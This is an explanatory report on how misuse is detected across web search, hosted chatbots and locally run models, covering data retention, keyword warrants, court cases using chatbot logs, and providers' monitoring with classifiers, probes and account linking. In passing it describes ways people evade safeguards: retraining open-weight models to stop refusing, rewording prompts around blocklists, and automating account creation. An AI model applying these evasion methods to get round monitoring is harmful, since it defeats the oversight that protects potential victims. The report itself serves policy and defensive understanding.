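# How detectable is misuse across hosted AI services, web search and locally run models

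## What counts as detecting misuse, and what records does each channel create?

Detecting misuse means finding out that someone has used a tool to plan, prepare or carry out serious harm or crime. With search engines and AI chatbots, this depends largely on whether anybody kept a record of who typed which words, when, and from which connection. A person who wants help with a crime can put the same question to a web search engine, an AI model on a company's servers, or an AI model on their own computer. The answers may be similar, but the records differ, and different people hold them.

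A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, produces text in reply to a typed request, called a prompt. Its replies depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers learned during training. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers. Users reach it through an app such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or through an API, which lets other software send it requests. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. When someone runs such a model on their own computer, it is called a locally run model, and no outside company processes the prompts.

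Open-weight models are not always run locally. A company can put one on its own servers and sell access to it, and that company then receives every prompt. Ollama, a popular tool for running models at home, also offers cloud-hosted models, and under its *Privacy Policy* (2026) the company briefly processes prompts to those models in order to answer them. People who do run models locally need not use outdated ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that open-weight models lagged less than a year behind the leading closed ones, though the largest of them need more memory than an ordinary laptop has.

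### Where the question goes

Someone who wants to know which household poison is hard to trace might be planning a murder, writing a detective novel, or curious after watching a detective show.

If someone types a question into Google, Google's servers record it in a log, which is a running record that computers make automatically as they handle requests. Google's *Key terms* includes a sample log entry for a search for "cars". It consists of the date and time, the search words, the browser and operating system, an identifying number from a cookie (a small file that lets a site recognise a returning browser), and the IP address (the number that an internet service provider assigns to a connection). The entry doesn't name the person searching, so to get from an IP address to a person, an investigator usually needs the service provider's records as well, and then has to work out who in the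 household was typing.

A Google account makes it easier to link a query to a person. When a user has signed in and left the history setting on, Google saves the queries, the results the person viewed, any AI-written answers and an approximate location, according to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*. Turning the setting off removes the easiest link between new queries and a name by keeping them out of the account, but Google still receives the queries and collects data that it does not associate with the account. A saved search may not be the account holder's, since Google warns that the history on a shared device may include another person's activity.

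Retention, the length of time a holder keeps a record, varies for search data. Users can set Google to erase their saved history automatically after 3, 18 or 36 months, or not at all. In the advertising data in its server logs, Google removes part of the IP address after nine months and the cookie information after 18. Data deleted from an account generally takes about two months to clear from Google's systems, and encrypted backups can hold a copy for up to six months. Google also keeps some data longer for security or legal reasons. The browser may keep its own history, and most website operators log visits to their pages.

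When someone asks a hosted chatbot a question, the provider's servers receive the prompt, run the model and send back the reply. The provider normally saves both the prompt and the reply under the user's account. This record is fuller than a search log because people tend to explain themselves to a chatbot. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about untraceable poisons may also mention a husband, his evening routine and a life insurance policy, while a search log would show only the few words typed.

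The large consumer services differ in how long they keep such conversations:

- ChatGPT keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them and then erases them within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. "Temporary" chats, which do not appear in the user's history, may stay on file for up to 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.
- Claude's consumer plans follow a similar 30-day rule after deletion. But if automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, may keep the text for up to two years and the scores its systems gave it for up to seven, as Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains.
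- Gemini deletes chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period, and holds temporary chats for 72 hours. Chats that human reviewers have read stay for up to three years, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes these as disconnected from the user's account.

A court can override these default periods. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) recounts how a judge in the New York Times Company's copyright case against OpenAI ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. A user who deleted a chat during such an order could not be sure it was gone.

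With a locally run model, the question never leaves the machine. The computer produces the reply itself and can do so with the internet connection off. Ollama states that it has no access to prompts that people process locally. It may hold an IP address, a record of which models someone downloaded and some usage counts, which could show that a person downloaded a model but not that they asked it about poison. Any record of the question is on the device, and how complete it is depends on the program. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) reports recovering entire test conversations from one popular program and nothing from the disk after interactive sessions with another. No company sets a retention period, so any record lasts until the user deletes it, and sometimes a while longer.

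### Zero data retention

Businesses that use hosted models through an API can sometimes get zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after processing them. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts, replies and the results of classifiers, which are automated systems that score content for signs of misuse. Zero data retention excludes the customer's content from those logs.

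The arrangement does slightly less than its name suggests. OpenAI's servers still have to process each prompt to answer it. If a scan suggests that an uploaded image shows child sexual abuse, OpenAI still keeps the image for manual review. Its audit logs also still record administrative events, such as the creation of a new user or access key. OpenAI can therefore examine a request as it passes through and knows which customer sent it, but apart from flagged images, it can't go back and look at last week's requests.

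That loss matters because some misuse can't be detected by examining each request separately. An OpenAI executive gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or which security tools can detect an intruder (quoted in Axios, 2026, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*). Either question could come from a systems administrator. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a cruder case, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through.

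In June 2026 Anthropic therefore began to require 30 days of retention from business customers who use its most capable models. Many of them, especially in regulated industries, found that hard to accept. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers are now temporarily exempt while the company introduces a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic's software still looks for patterns, but Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the resulting flags go to the customer's staff and don't require review by Anthropic employees. OpenAI has a comparable system, which Axios described as sending the company a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. If a bank employee asked a model the poison question under Anthropic's arrangement, a colleague in the bank's security department would be best placed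 to read it.

None of this applies to ordinary consumers. Someone who types the question into a personal ChatGPT or Claude account leaves a record under the consumer rules above.

### Five meanings of "detection"

Whether misuse of a channel is detectable depends on what the record will be used for. Discussions often treat five different tasks as one.

The first is noticing, which means that a person or a system picks the request out from all the others. This is difficult for the poison question even with perfect records, because a murderer and a novelist may ask it in the same words. A hosted chatbot provides more evidence than a search box, since the rest of the conversation may reveal the motive. With a locally run model, normally nobody is in a position to notice.

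Identifying the person responsible is a separate problem from detecting misuse. A provider may be quite sure that a conversation shows misuse but have only a throwaway email address for the user. When a business builds its own app on an API, the provider's customer is the business, and only the business may know who was typing. With locally run models, investigators generally have a suspect first and learn of the conversation only after seizing that person's computer.

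Intervening in time requires both of these steps and then someone with the power to act, all before the harm occurs. It is the most demanding of the five tasks, and a channel that doesn't allow it can still provide good evidence for the fourth, proving a case afterwards. Search histories are a familiar example. Malkin cites the case of a New Jersey nurse accused of murdering her husband, in which investigators found searches such as "How to commit murder" after his death. A conversation with a locally run model, saved on a seized laptop, could be equally useful to a prosecutor, even though no company ever saw it.

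The amount of misuse is hard to measure in every channel. A provider can count only what its own systems flag. Court records are also incomplete. Waldvogel and De Vynck, in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, report a Washington Post review that found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years, and they note that police and civil litigants need not present everything they obtain. The number of investigations that drew on such logs is therefore probably higher, but nobody knows by how much. For locally run models, providers lack even a partial count.

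Noticing misuse and intervening in time mainly require proactive detection, in which a provider examines activity on its own service before anyone asks. Proving misuse requires retrospective evidence, which is records that investigators obtain from a provider or a device after a crime or a suspicion. The two overlap somewhat, because police can also use search records to find a new suspect. They do this with a keyword warrant, a court order that makes a search company identify everyone who searched for given words in a given period.

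### Who is in a position to see

The third group of possible observers, besides providers and investigators, is everyone else, including victims, relatives, doctors, shopkeepers and social media platforms. They rarely see the question, but they may see what the person does with the answer. What they can see does not depend on which tool the person used.

| | Search engine | Hosted chatbot | Locally run model | Whatever the channel |
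|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the poisoning | The search company, if it examines the query; the operator of any page the person opens | The provider's automated systems, and sometimes its staff; on some business accounts, the employer | Someone with access to the computer | The seller of the substance; a friend in whom the person confides |
| During it | The search company, if the person keeps searching | The provider, with the earlier conversation as context if it kept one | Someone with access to the computer | The victim, the household, doctors |
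| Afterwards | Police, through a legal demand to the company or a search of the device | Police, by the same routes, or because the provider contacts them | Police, if they seize the device and a record survives on it | Toxicologists, witnesses, the shop's sales records |

Observers often need one another to detect misuse. In Palm Beach County, Florida, according to a police affidavit that TechSpot describes, OpenAI contacted the FBI after a ChatGPT user repeatedly wrote of plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. The FBI alerted local police, who identified the woman and learned that she had been getting anonymous messages from the user since the breakup. The police could then connect those messages to the plans OpenAI had reported. If the user had confided in a locally run model instead, the woman would still have received the messages, but OpenAI would not have had the plans to report.

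### Losing refusals and losing visibility

Refusal and visibility are independent, though arguments about open-weight models often treat the loss of both as a single loss. Developers train most chatbots to refuse certain requests, which denies the user an answer. Visibility means that someone other than the user can see that the request was made. A search engine will return results for the poison question and still log it. A locally run model with its original training intact may refuse to answer it, and only the user will know.

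Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further until it stops refusing, and can run it without a provider's monitoring. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) notes both effects in its summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found misuse of open-weight models harder to prevent and harder to trace. If a company hosts a model that someone has stripped of its refusals, the company can still see the prompts. Under zero data retention, by contrast, the model refuses as before and Anthropic continues to apply its real-time classifiers, but the stored history is gone.

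For the poison question, losing visibility probably matters more than losing the refusal, because toxicology is in libraries and a determined person can get past a refusal by reading. But when a question takes real expertise to answer, a refusal may withhold something the person could not easily find elsewhere. The order in which people try the channels also affects what is recorded. Someone who turns to a locally run model after a hosted chatbot refuses has already left the question in the provider's records.

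## What have search histories and chatbot logs contributed to prosecutions?

American prosecutors have used search histories for about twenty years and chatbot logs for about two. In most known cases, police already had a suspect, and the searches or chats helped show what that person knew or intended. More rarely, they have led police to someone they had no reason to suspect. Those cases have required records held by companies, because investigators cannot search the laptop of someone they have not yet identified.

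### Three routes to the record

The simplest way for police to get search histories and chatbot logs is from a phone or computer, which they seize under a search warrant or ask the owner to unlock. Michael Price, a lawyer at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that "most people consent", and that chatbot conversations often enter criminal cases this way. If the owner is signed in to ChatGPT, an officer scrolling through the app can read chats stored on OpenAI's servers rather than on the phone, without involving OpenAI.

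Police can also demand a named person's account data from the provider. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act, a law from the 1980s, governs these demands. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that police need anything from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the information they want. In general, it is easier for them to find out who owns an account than to read what the owner typed.

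A keyword warrant works in the opposite direction, from words such as the address of a burgled house to the people who searched for them. The Congressional Research Service describes how Google handles such a warrant:

1. Google employees write a text query that matches the warrant and run it against billions of daily records from Google Search and Google Maps.
2. The matches often include longer searches that contain the words. A warrant for "123 Main Street" might return "who lives at 123 Main Street, Springfield".
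3. Google removes the account identifiers and gives police a file with each search, its date and time, the approximate location and the results that the person received.
4. Police set aside the entries that look irrelevant. Google then identifies the remaining users, though police may need a second warrant for this.

When someone has used a locally run model, only the device route is open.

### Histories on a household computer

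In May 2004, suitcases holding the remains of William McGuire, a New Jersey man, turned up in the Chesapeake Bay. Investigators suspected his wife, Melanie McGuire, the nurse mentioned earlier. They found that someone had used a computer from the couple's home to search for "undetectable poisons" and "how to commit murder" in the days before he disappeared. A jury convicted her of murder in 2007.

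The searches were damaging largely because they matched events away from the computer. Someone had looked up Pennsylvania's gun laws, and Melanie McGuire had bought a gun in Pennsylvania shortly before her husband vanished. Someone had also looked up chloral hydrate, a sedative, and a pharmacy had filled a prescription for it in the name of a patient at the clinic where she worked. Without the gun and the prescription, the alarming searches would have been weaker evidence against her, because more than one person could use the computer.

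The prosecution of Casey Anthony in Florida had much less success with the same kind of evidence. In July 2011 a jury acquitted her of murdering her two-year-old daughter, Caylee. Prosecutors had emphasized searches about chloroform on the family's computer, but Anthony's mother testified that she had made those searches herself. The prosecution also used an incorrect figure of 84 visits to one page about chloroform. The designer of the software that produced the figure later concluded that there had been a single visit.

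Investigators had also overlooked a more important search, for "fool-proof" suffocation (with the last word misspelled), made on the day Caylee was last known to be alive. The sheriff's office acknowledged the error in November 2012. Its examiner had extracted 17 entries from Internet Explorer but missed more than 1,200 in Firefox, which Anthony commonly used. Even the suffocation search might not have settled the case, because Anthony's lawyer has attributed it to her father.

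Both trials depended on who had been at the keyboard, which a browser history can't establish by itself. The Anthony case also shows that a complete record is of little use if the examiner looks in the wrong place. The results of a device search depend heavily on the examiner's skill, and most local police forces have few specialists.

### How a search led police to John Kurtz

*Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, a Pennsylvania case, is the clearest example of a search record leading police to a suspect when they had none. In July 2016, a man entered the home of a woman the courts call K.M. while her husband was working overnight. He took her away in a vehicle, raped her, and left her in a secluded area 0.7 miles from her house.

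That September a state trooper asked for a warrant directed at Google. The supporting affidavit, a sworn statement, appears in the concurring opinion of Chief Justice Todd (2025) in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. John Edward Kurtz*. The trooper reasoned that the attack was probably planned and that the attacker had probably looked K.M. up online, because she lived in a very small rural development that few people would know of and the attacker seemed to have known her husband would be out. The warrant covered searches for K.M.'s name, image or address from July 13 to July 20, the week before the assault, and the IP addresses they came from.

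Google replied more than a year later. Someone at a single IP address had searched for K.M.'s address twice, a few hours before the attack. The connection belonged to the home of John Kurtz, whom police had not suspected, according to law professor Orin Kerr's Volokh Conspiracy post *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?* This was only a lead, so police watched Kurtz and obtained a sample of his DNA, which matched DNA from the crime. He was convicted at trial in October 2020.

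The DNA tied Kurtz to the crime far more firmly than two searches could, but police needed a name before they could make the comparison, and they got one from Google's records. Google's reply took more than a year, which is too slow to interrupt a crime.

Kurtz argued that the warrant was a "shot in the dark", since nothing in the affidavit showed that the attacker had used Google or any other search engine. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and two associations of defence lawyers, which supported him, compared the warrant to permission to search every house in part of a town in the hope of finding something in writing. They added that an attacker who already knew K.M. would not have needed to look up her address. The affidavit lends this some support, since the trooper also thought that the attacker had probably followed her home.

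Todd still found the inference reasonable. The law requires only a "fair probability" that the evidence will be in the place police want to search, and the remote house, the husband's absence and the near-universal use of Google together met that standard. Prosecutors who supported the warrant also stressed that it was narrow, covering only seven days and one person's name and address. That is probably the best argument for it. Few people have any reason to look up a particular house in a small rural development, so the warrant exposed few people.

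### Do people have a right to privacy in what they search for?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution normally requires police to get a warrant before they search something that a person can reasonably expect to keep private. Under the third-party doctrine, however, people lose that expectation for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The US Supreme Court developed the doctrine in the 1970s, in cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers. In 2018, in *Carpenter v. United States*, the Court made an exception for records of which phone masts a mobile phone has connected to, because those records are extremely revealing and nobody with a phone can avoid creating them.

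If the doctrine applies to search terms, the Fourth Amendment doesn't require a warrant for them. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court considered this question in the Kurtz case, which it decided on December 16, 2025, without a majority opinion. Three of the seven justices found no right to privacy in ordinary internet searches. Three others, including Todd, upheld the warrant because there was probable cause, so they did not need to decide whether search terms are private. One of those three, Justice Mundy, wrote that she would agree with the first group if she had to answer. Justice Donohue dissented. The conviction stood, but the court set no binding rule on the privacy of searches.

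Justice Wecht, who wrote for the first group, argued that searching online is a choice. People can't carry a phone without leaving a trail, he reasoned, but they can telephone a restaurant instead of booking online, or read about dinosaurs in a library. Donohue's dissent in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. John Edward Kurtz* (2025) rejects the conclusion that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy when they use Google. She says Google handles between 85 and 90 percent of American searches and is as hard to avoid as a phone.

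Colorado's highest court had reached the opposite conclusion two years earlier, in *People v. Seymour*. In 2020 an arsonist set fire to a house in Denver and killed five people. Police obtained warrants for Google searches of the address made in the 15 days before the fire, and Google's responses led them to five IP addresses and eventually to a suspect. As in Pennsylvania, police used search records to find someone they had not identified by other means.

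The Colorado court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their search history under the state constitution. It found that the warrant described precisely enough what police could look for, and it assumed, without deciding, that the warrant lacked probable cause. It still let prosecutors use the evidence under the good-faith exception, which allows courts to admit evidence from a defective warrant if the police honestly and reasonably relied on it. Brookings' *Keyword search warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2024) notes that Pennsylvania does not recognise this exception for breaches of its state constitution. If Kurtz had persuaded the court there that the warrant violated that constitution, prosecutors would have lost the search records.

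Kerr points out that judges in the two cases used Google's terms of service to support opposite conclusions, in Colorado that police needed a warrant and in Pennsylvania that they didn't. Kerr regards the terms as a crutch in both cases and considers the underlying question close.

### What *Chatrie* changes

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026 made the answer somewhat clearer. The case began with the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union. Police had footage of the robber, apparently talking on a phone, but no name. They served Google with a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify the phones that were in a given area at a given time. Google gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

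The justices decided, six to three, that police conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to share the data, since Google's Location History feature is optional. Justice Kagan replied for the majority that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something, and that people don't give up their privacy by using a phone in the ordinary way. She compared location records to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them.

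This is hard to reconcile with Wecht's argument about restaurants and libraries, because if switching on an optional feature isn't a voluntary surrender of privacy, it is hard to see why pressing "Enter" should be. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the ruling casts "serious doubt" on the third-party doctrine for digital information. The defence lawyers' association NACDL goes further, advising its members to challenge earlier rulings that denied privacy in searches and to argue that prompts to AI chatbots deserve the same protection.

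Still, *Chatrie* is about location, and a court could treat search terms differently because people type them for a company to read and answer. The Congressional Research Service, in its September 2026 update, considers it uncertain whether the ruling covers keyword searches. The justices have begun to apply the ruling to other geofence cases, sending two back to lower courts the day after the decision, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026).

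The justices left open whether a warrant can be valid if it names no suspect and makes a company search everybody's records, and they sent *Chatrie* back to the lower court on this point. This question may matter more to investigators than whether they need a warrant. The police in the Kurtz and Seymour cases had warrants anyway, so requiring them would have changed little, but a ruling that no warrant of this kind can be valid could end the practice. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached that conclusion about geofence warrants in 2024, noting that Google had to search 592 million accounts to answer one. The Colorado court took the opposite view of keyword warrants, reasoning that the search terms work as a filter, so the size of the database matters less.

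The good-faith exception will probably protect many past convictions, including Chatrie's own. But the dispute no longer has much practical effect on Google's own location data. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Police can still get location history from a person's phone, but only once they know whose phone to seize. Investigators face much the same limit when someone switches from a hosted chatbot to a locally run model.

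### Chatbot logs in court

The Washington Post review by Waldvogel and De Vynck, which counted 12 cases, describes civil suits as well as prosecutions. In one suit, a tire salesman whose former employer was suing him had asked ChatGPT whether his email provider could recover a message he had deleted. The employer found the conversation after his lawyer volunteered a search of his devices. The judge ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees.

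The criminal cases often begin with a device and a person the police already suspect. Police already suspected Ryan Schaefer, a student in Missouri, of damaging 17 cars when he agreed to let them search his phone in September 2025. At around 3:47 a.m. on the night of the damage, he had asked ChatGPT how much trouble he was in and whether there was "any way they could know it was me". Police relied on the chat to arrest him. He later pleaded guilty and received five years of probation.

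In the Palm Beach County case, by contrast, OpenAI's report to the FBI started the investigation. The user, Darren Zhou, pleaded guilty in August 2026 to charges based on both his chats and his messages to his ex-girlfriend, and a judge sentenced him to eight years of probation.

### The Palisades fire

In the best-known prosecution involving a chatbot, prosecutors accused Jonathan Rinderknecht of starting a smaller blaze that later became the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people and destroyed much of the Pacific Palisades district of Los Angeles in January 2025. According to Malkin, officials cited images of a burning city that Rinderknecht had generated with ChatGPT and a question he had asked it about whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire.

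Rinderknecht had called 911 about the first fire himself, and investigators had spoken to him within weeks, so they did not find him through the chat logs. Malkin does not say whether officials got the chats from OpenAI or from one of Rinderknecht's devices.

It is also unclear how much the logs proved. Someone who had accidentally started a fire with a cigarette might ask that question in a panic, and an onlooker might ask it while wondering about the cause. When prosecutors charged him, they suggested he was trying to create evidence of an innocent explanation. The first trial ended without a verdict in June 2026, with ten jurors in favour of acquittal, according to AP's *10 jurors said Palisades Fire suspect isn't guilty* (2026). A second jury convicted him of arson in November, as Scripps News' *Man accused of sparking deadly Palisades Fire found guilty of arson* (2026) reports. Jurors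 don't have to explain their verdicts, so the outcome doesn't show how much weight either jury gave to ChatGPT.

### A warrant that starts with a prompt

Investigators have also tried something close to a keyword warrant on OpenAI, in the Maine case *United States v. Hoehner*. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes it as the first known federal warrant requiring OpenAI to search for an unknown user by their prompts. Forbes revealed the warrant in October 2025 and reported that undercover agents had been talking to the suspected administrator of a child-abuse website. The suspect mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some harmless prompts, and the government asked OpenAI who had typed them.

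Forbes reported that the agents had identified the suspect from personal details he gave away in conversation with them. OpenAI's records only supported that identification. The case shows that a court will approve a warrant of this kind, but it is not an example of a prompt search finding someone.

The agents also had the rare advantage of knowing some of the suspect's prompts. In most cases, police would have to guess the wording. People search for an address in much the same few words, but they can ask a chatbot a question in many different ways and spread it over several messages. A provider could search by meaning instead of exact words, but the results would include many more innocent people. Damien Diggs, a former federal prosecutor, expects many more warrants of this kind, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025).

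### Can a chat with an AI be confidential?

Attorney-client privilege protects what people tell their lawyers to get legal advice, even when prosecutors have a warrant. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, discussed possible defence strategies with the chatbot Claude after learning that he was the subject of a federal fraud investigation. Investigators found the conversations when they searched his devices under a warrant, and Heppner tried to extend the privilege to them.

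In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that prosecutors could read Heppner's chats with Claude. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to consult it. Chats might therefore be protected when a lawyer does direct a client to use an AI tool. A jury convicted Heppner in May of securities fraud, wire fraud and other offences. The chats came from a device and did not help investigators identify him, since he wrote them in response to an investigation he already knew about.

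*Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (Dunning, Kolodner and colleagues, 2026) describes the Heppner decision as one of the first two on AI and privilege. A different federal court issued the other on the same day and reached the opposite conclusion, according to the *AI + Emerging Tech Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the National Association of Attorneys General. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that chats with an AI should have protection similar to that for conversations with doctors and lawyers, but a person under investigation would be unwise to rely on such protection for now.

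### What a conversation reveals that a query does not

Kurtz's searches contained only an address, which showed that someone in his house was interested in where K.M. lived, and police had to work out the rest. A chatbot log may also preserve why the person asked a question, how they reacted to the answer and what they wanted to know next.

*How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations* (Levenson, CNN, 2026) describes an example from a Florida double-murder case. Prosecutors allege that Hisham Abugharbieh asked ChatGPT what happens to a human who is put in a garbage bag and thrown in a dumpster. When ChatGPT replied that this sounded dangerous, he allegedly asked, "How would they find out". A crime writer might ask the first question, but the follow-up is harder to explain innocently because it is about avoiding discovery. A search log might have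 preserved the two questions as unrelated entries, or not at all.

A chatbot's reply can also be evidence. If someone gets a reply that a dose is lethal, they will find it difficult to claim later that they didn't know. A search log may list the pages Google returned, but it doesn't prove that the person read them.

Price, the defence lawyer, seems to go too far in saying that with a chatbot "there's no guessing at what your thought process is". The Palisades case required a good deal of guessing. Another case that might require it is that of Ja-Zion Robertson, an 18-year-old in Virginia, who asked Snapchat's chatbot, "What if I shot them if they step on my property with hostile intent?" This could be a plan or a question about the law of self-defence. Robertson received 25 years for first-degree murder, but the sentence doesn't show that the question alone would have established intent.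 People also exaggerate to chatbots, write fiction with them and test what they will answer. A longer record usually helps by giving a jury more to interpret, but the jury still needs other evidence.

### How often governments ask

Government requests to OpenAI have risen steeply. The earlier figures here come from OpenAI's report for the first half of 2024, and the later ones from its *Trust & transparency*.

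| Type of request | January–June 2024 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Non-content (for example, the account holder's name or login records) | 29 | 620 |
| Content (prompts, replies and files) | 8 | 146 |
| Emergency (someone may be in immediate danger) | 0 | 28 |

Both main categories of request grew about twentyfold in two years. Some of this increase reflects the growth of ChatGPT, which had 900 million weekly users by March 2026, according to Malkin. Police have also learned that the records exist and how to ask for them. OpenAI does not have to grant every request. In the second half of 2025 it disclosed data from just over 80 accounts, more than four times as many as a year before.

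These numbers are still tiny for a service of that size. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, and those were only one kind of demand for one kind of data. By 2021 they made up more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States. This growth suggests that demand can rise very quickly once investigators discover a useful source, and demands to OpenAI may be starting to grow in a similar way.

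The number of warrants also depends on what data a company keeps. Apple reported 36 geofence warrants in 2022 and 26 in 2023. Google had built an enormous central database of its users' movements, and its users are presumably no more likely than Apple's customers to be near a crime.

None of these figures includes chats that police read on a suspect's own phone. No company sees these phone searches, and they may well outnumber the 146 content requests if Price is right about how often people consent to them.

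### Why prosecutions are a biased sample

These cases can't show that people who commit crimes tend to research them online, or that the research tends to give them away. Each case came to public attention because police knew about a crime and had a suspect, a record survived, and a prosecutor chose to use it, and nobody counts the searches that never led to a prosecution.

Most searches that never appear in a trial are innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that in one country 50 people a year look up untraceable poisons and then poison someone, while 500,000 others look them up because they are curious, worried or writing a novel. Only about one searcher in 10,000 would be a poisoner, but all 50 trials might feature a damning search, so newspaper readers could easily come to think of such searches as a reliable warning sign. A keyword warrant for "undetectable poisons" would therefore identify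 mostly innocent people. The warrant for K.M.'s address avoided this problem because so few people had any reason to search for it.

Public cases that rely on search histories or chatbot logs also leave out offenders who never look anything up, use a borrowed phone, or delete the history before anyone looks for it. Others are never caught, so nobody examines their devices. If careful offenders are more likely to escape, the public cases will over-represent careless people such as Schaefer, who asked ChatGPT whether anyone could identify him and then handed his phone to the police. A count of court cases also omits activity that a provider noticed but did not report, as happened before the February 2026 mass killing in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

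Failed warrants are even harder to study because there is usually no trial or published opinion when Google finds no matches, or finds only people with good alibis. The majority in *Chatrie* acknowledged "some uncertainty" about how often geofence warrants work, even though police had obtained thousands of them. Far fewer court decisions concern keyword warrants, and the two leading ones both involve warrants that succeeded. To estimate how often keyword warrants work, a researcher would need every one that Google has received and a record of what police did with the results.

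The same difficulty applies to comparisons between channels. A channel can appear often in court because criminals favour it, because it leaves good records, or because police have learned to ask for those records. If few prosecutions involve locally run models, offenders may seldom use them, or investigators may seldom find out when they do.

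## How do providers of hosted models look for misuse?

A company that runs a hosted model has to work out which of its records, if any, concern a crime, whereas police usually start with a crime and then look for records of it. ChatGPT alone has hundreds of millions of users, so employees can read only a tiny fraction of what people type, and software has to choose that fraction.

### From a signal to a ban

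OpenAI starts with automated systems that examine what users write and how they behave, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). They include:

- Classifiers, which are usually small and cheap enough to run on a great deal of traffic.
- Reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in steps before answering. They can consider whether the poison question comes with a plot outline or with a husband's evening routine. They cost more to run, so it makes sense to save them for conversations that something else has flagged.
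- Hash matching, which turns an image into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. It finds copies of images that someone has already catalogued, but not new ones.
- Blocklists, which are lists of forbidden items such as particular words or web addresses. A user who knows what is on the list can often get around it by rewording.

Anthropic also uses probes, small detectors that read a model's internal calculations as it processes a request. Only whoever is running the model can use them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic has extended its probes to cover behaviour typical of the most dangerous hackers it has banned.

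Some signals of misuse come from the account rather than the content of its messages. OpenAI banned a group of users who claimed to work for a Hong Kong consulting firm but wrote in the simplified characters typical of mainland China. They were active mostly during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. OpenAI doesn't mention payment data in its April description, though a shared bank card would be an obvious way to connect two accounts.

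When an automated system flags a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer examines the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time, because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without fully capturing the user's intent. For example, the reviewer might find that a user who asked about poison has been drafting a detective novel for six months. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer examination, or decide that the user has broken the rules.

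Context can also make an innocent-looking request suspicious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a user who asked for help rewriting a data-collection tool and improving its search features. Programmers often make such requests, but this user was collecting leaked security camera passwords so they could break into the cameras.

If the offence justifies a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off the user's access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. In a few cases, OpenAI contacts the police.

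### Linking accounts and learning from them

Banning one account achieves little if the user can easily open another. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a China-linked group that tried to use a script that automatically registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. The script's makers advertised that it could also bypass the text-message checks meant to stop bots.

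Providers try to identify whole networks of accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users in several countries, including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, who generated text about an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Some accounts produced articles, and others produced comments that appeared under them. One Russian-speaking user asked ChatGPT to translate instructions apparently meant for a colleague in Pakistan. An investigator could connect these people only by reading what they had typed and comparing it with what appeared online.

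According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's threat intelligence team detects suspicious activity, investigates it, identifies the people behind it where the evidence allows, and bans the accounts. The team then uses what it learns to improve Anthropic's classifiers, policies and products, and sometimes shares its findings with governments and other companies.

This feedback makes providers better at finding misuse that resembles what they have already found. Investigators have to learn of unfamiliar kinds of misuse in some other way.

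### Clio and patterns across many conversations

Some misuse can't be seen in any single conversation. A provider has no reason to investigate one user who asks for a two-line comment complaining about an electricity bill, but it probably does have a reason if dozens of accounts write in Chinese to ask for such comments, each in the voice of a different American.

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns across conversations while limiting how much of them its staff read. Clio uses Claude to summarise each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. It then groups conversations with similar summaries, writes a description of each group, and arranges the groups from broad topics to narrow ones. Analysts see these descriptions instead of the conversations. Clio also discards groups that involve too few people, since a description of a tiny group might identify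 someone.

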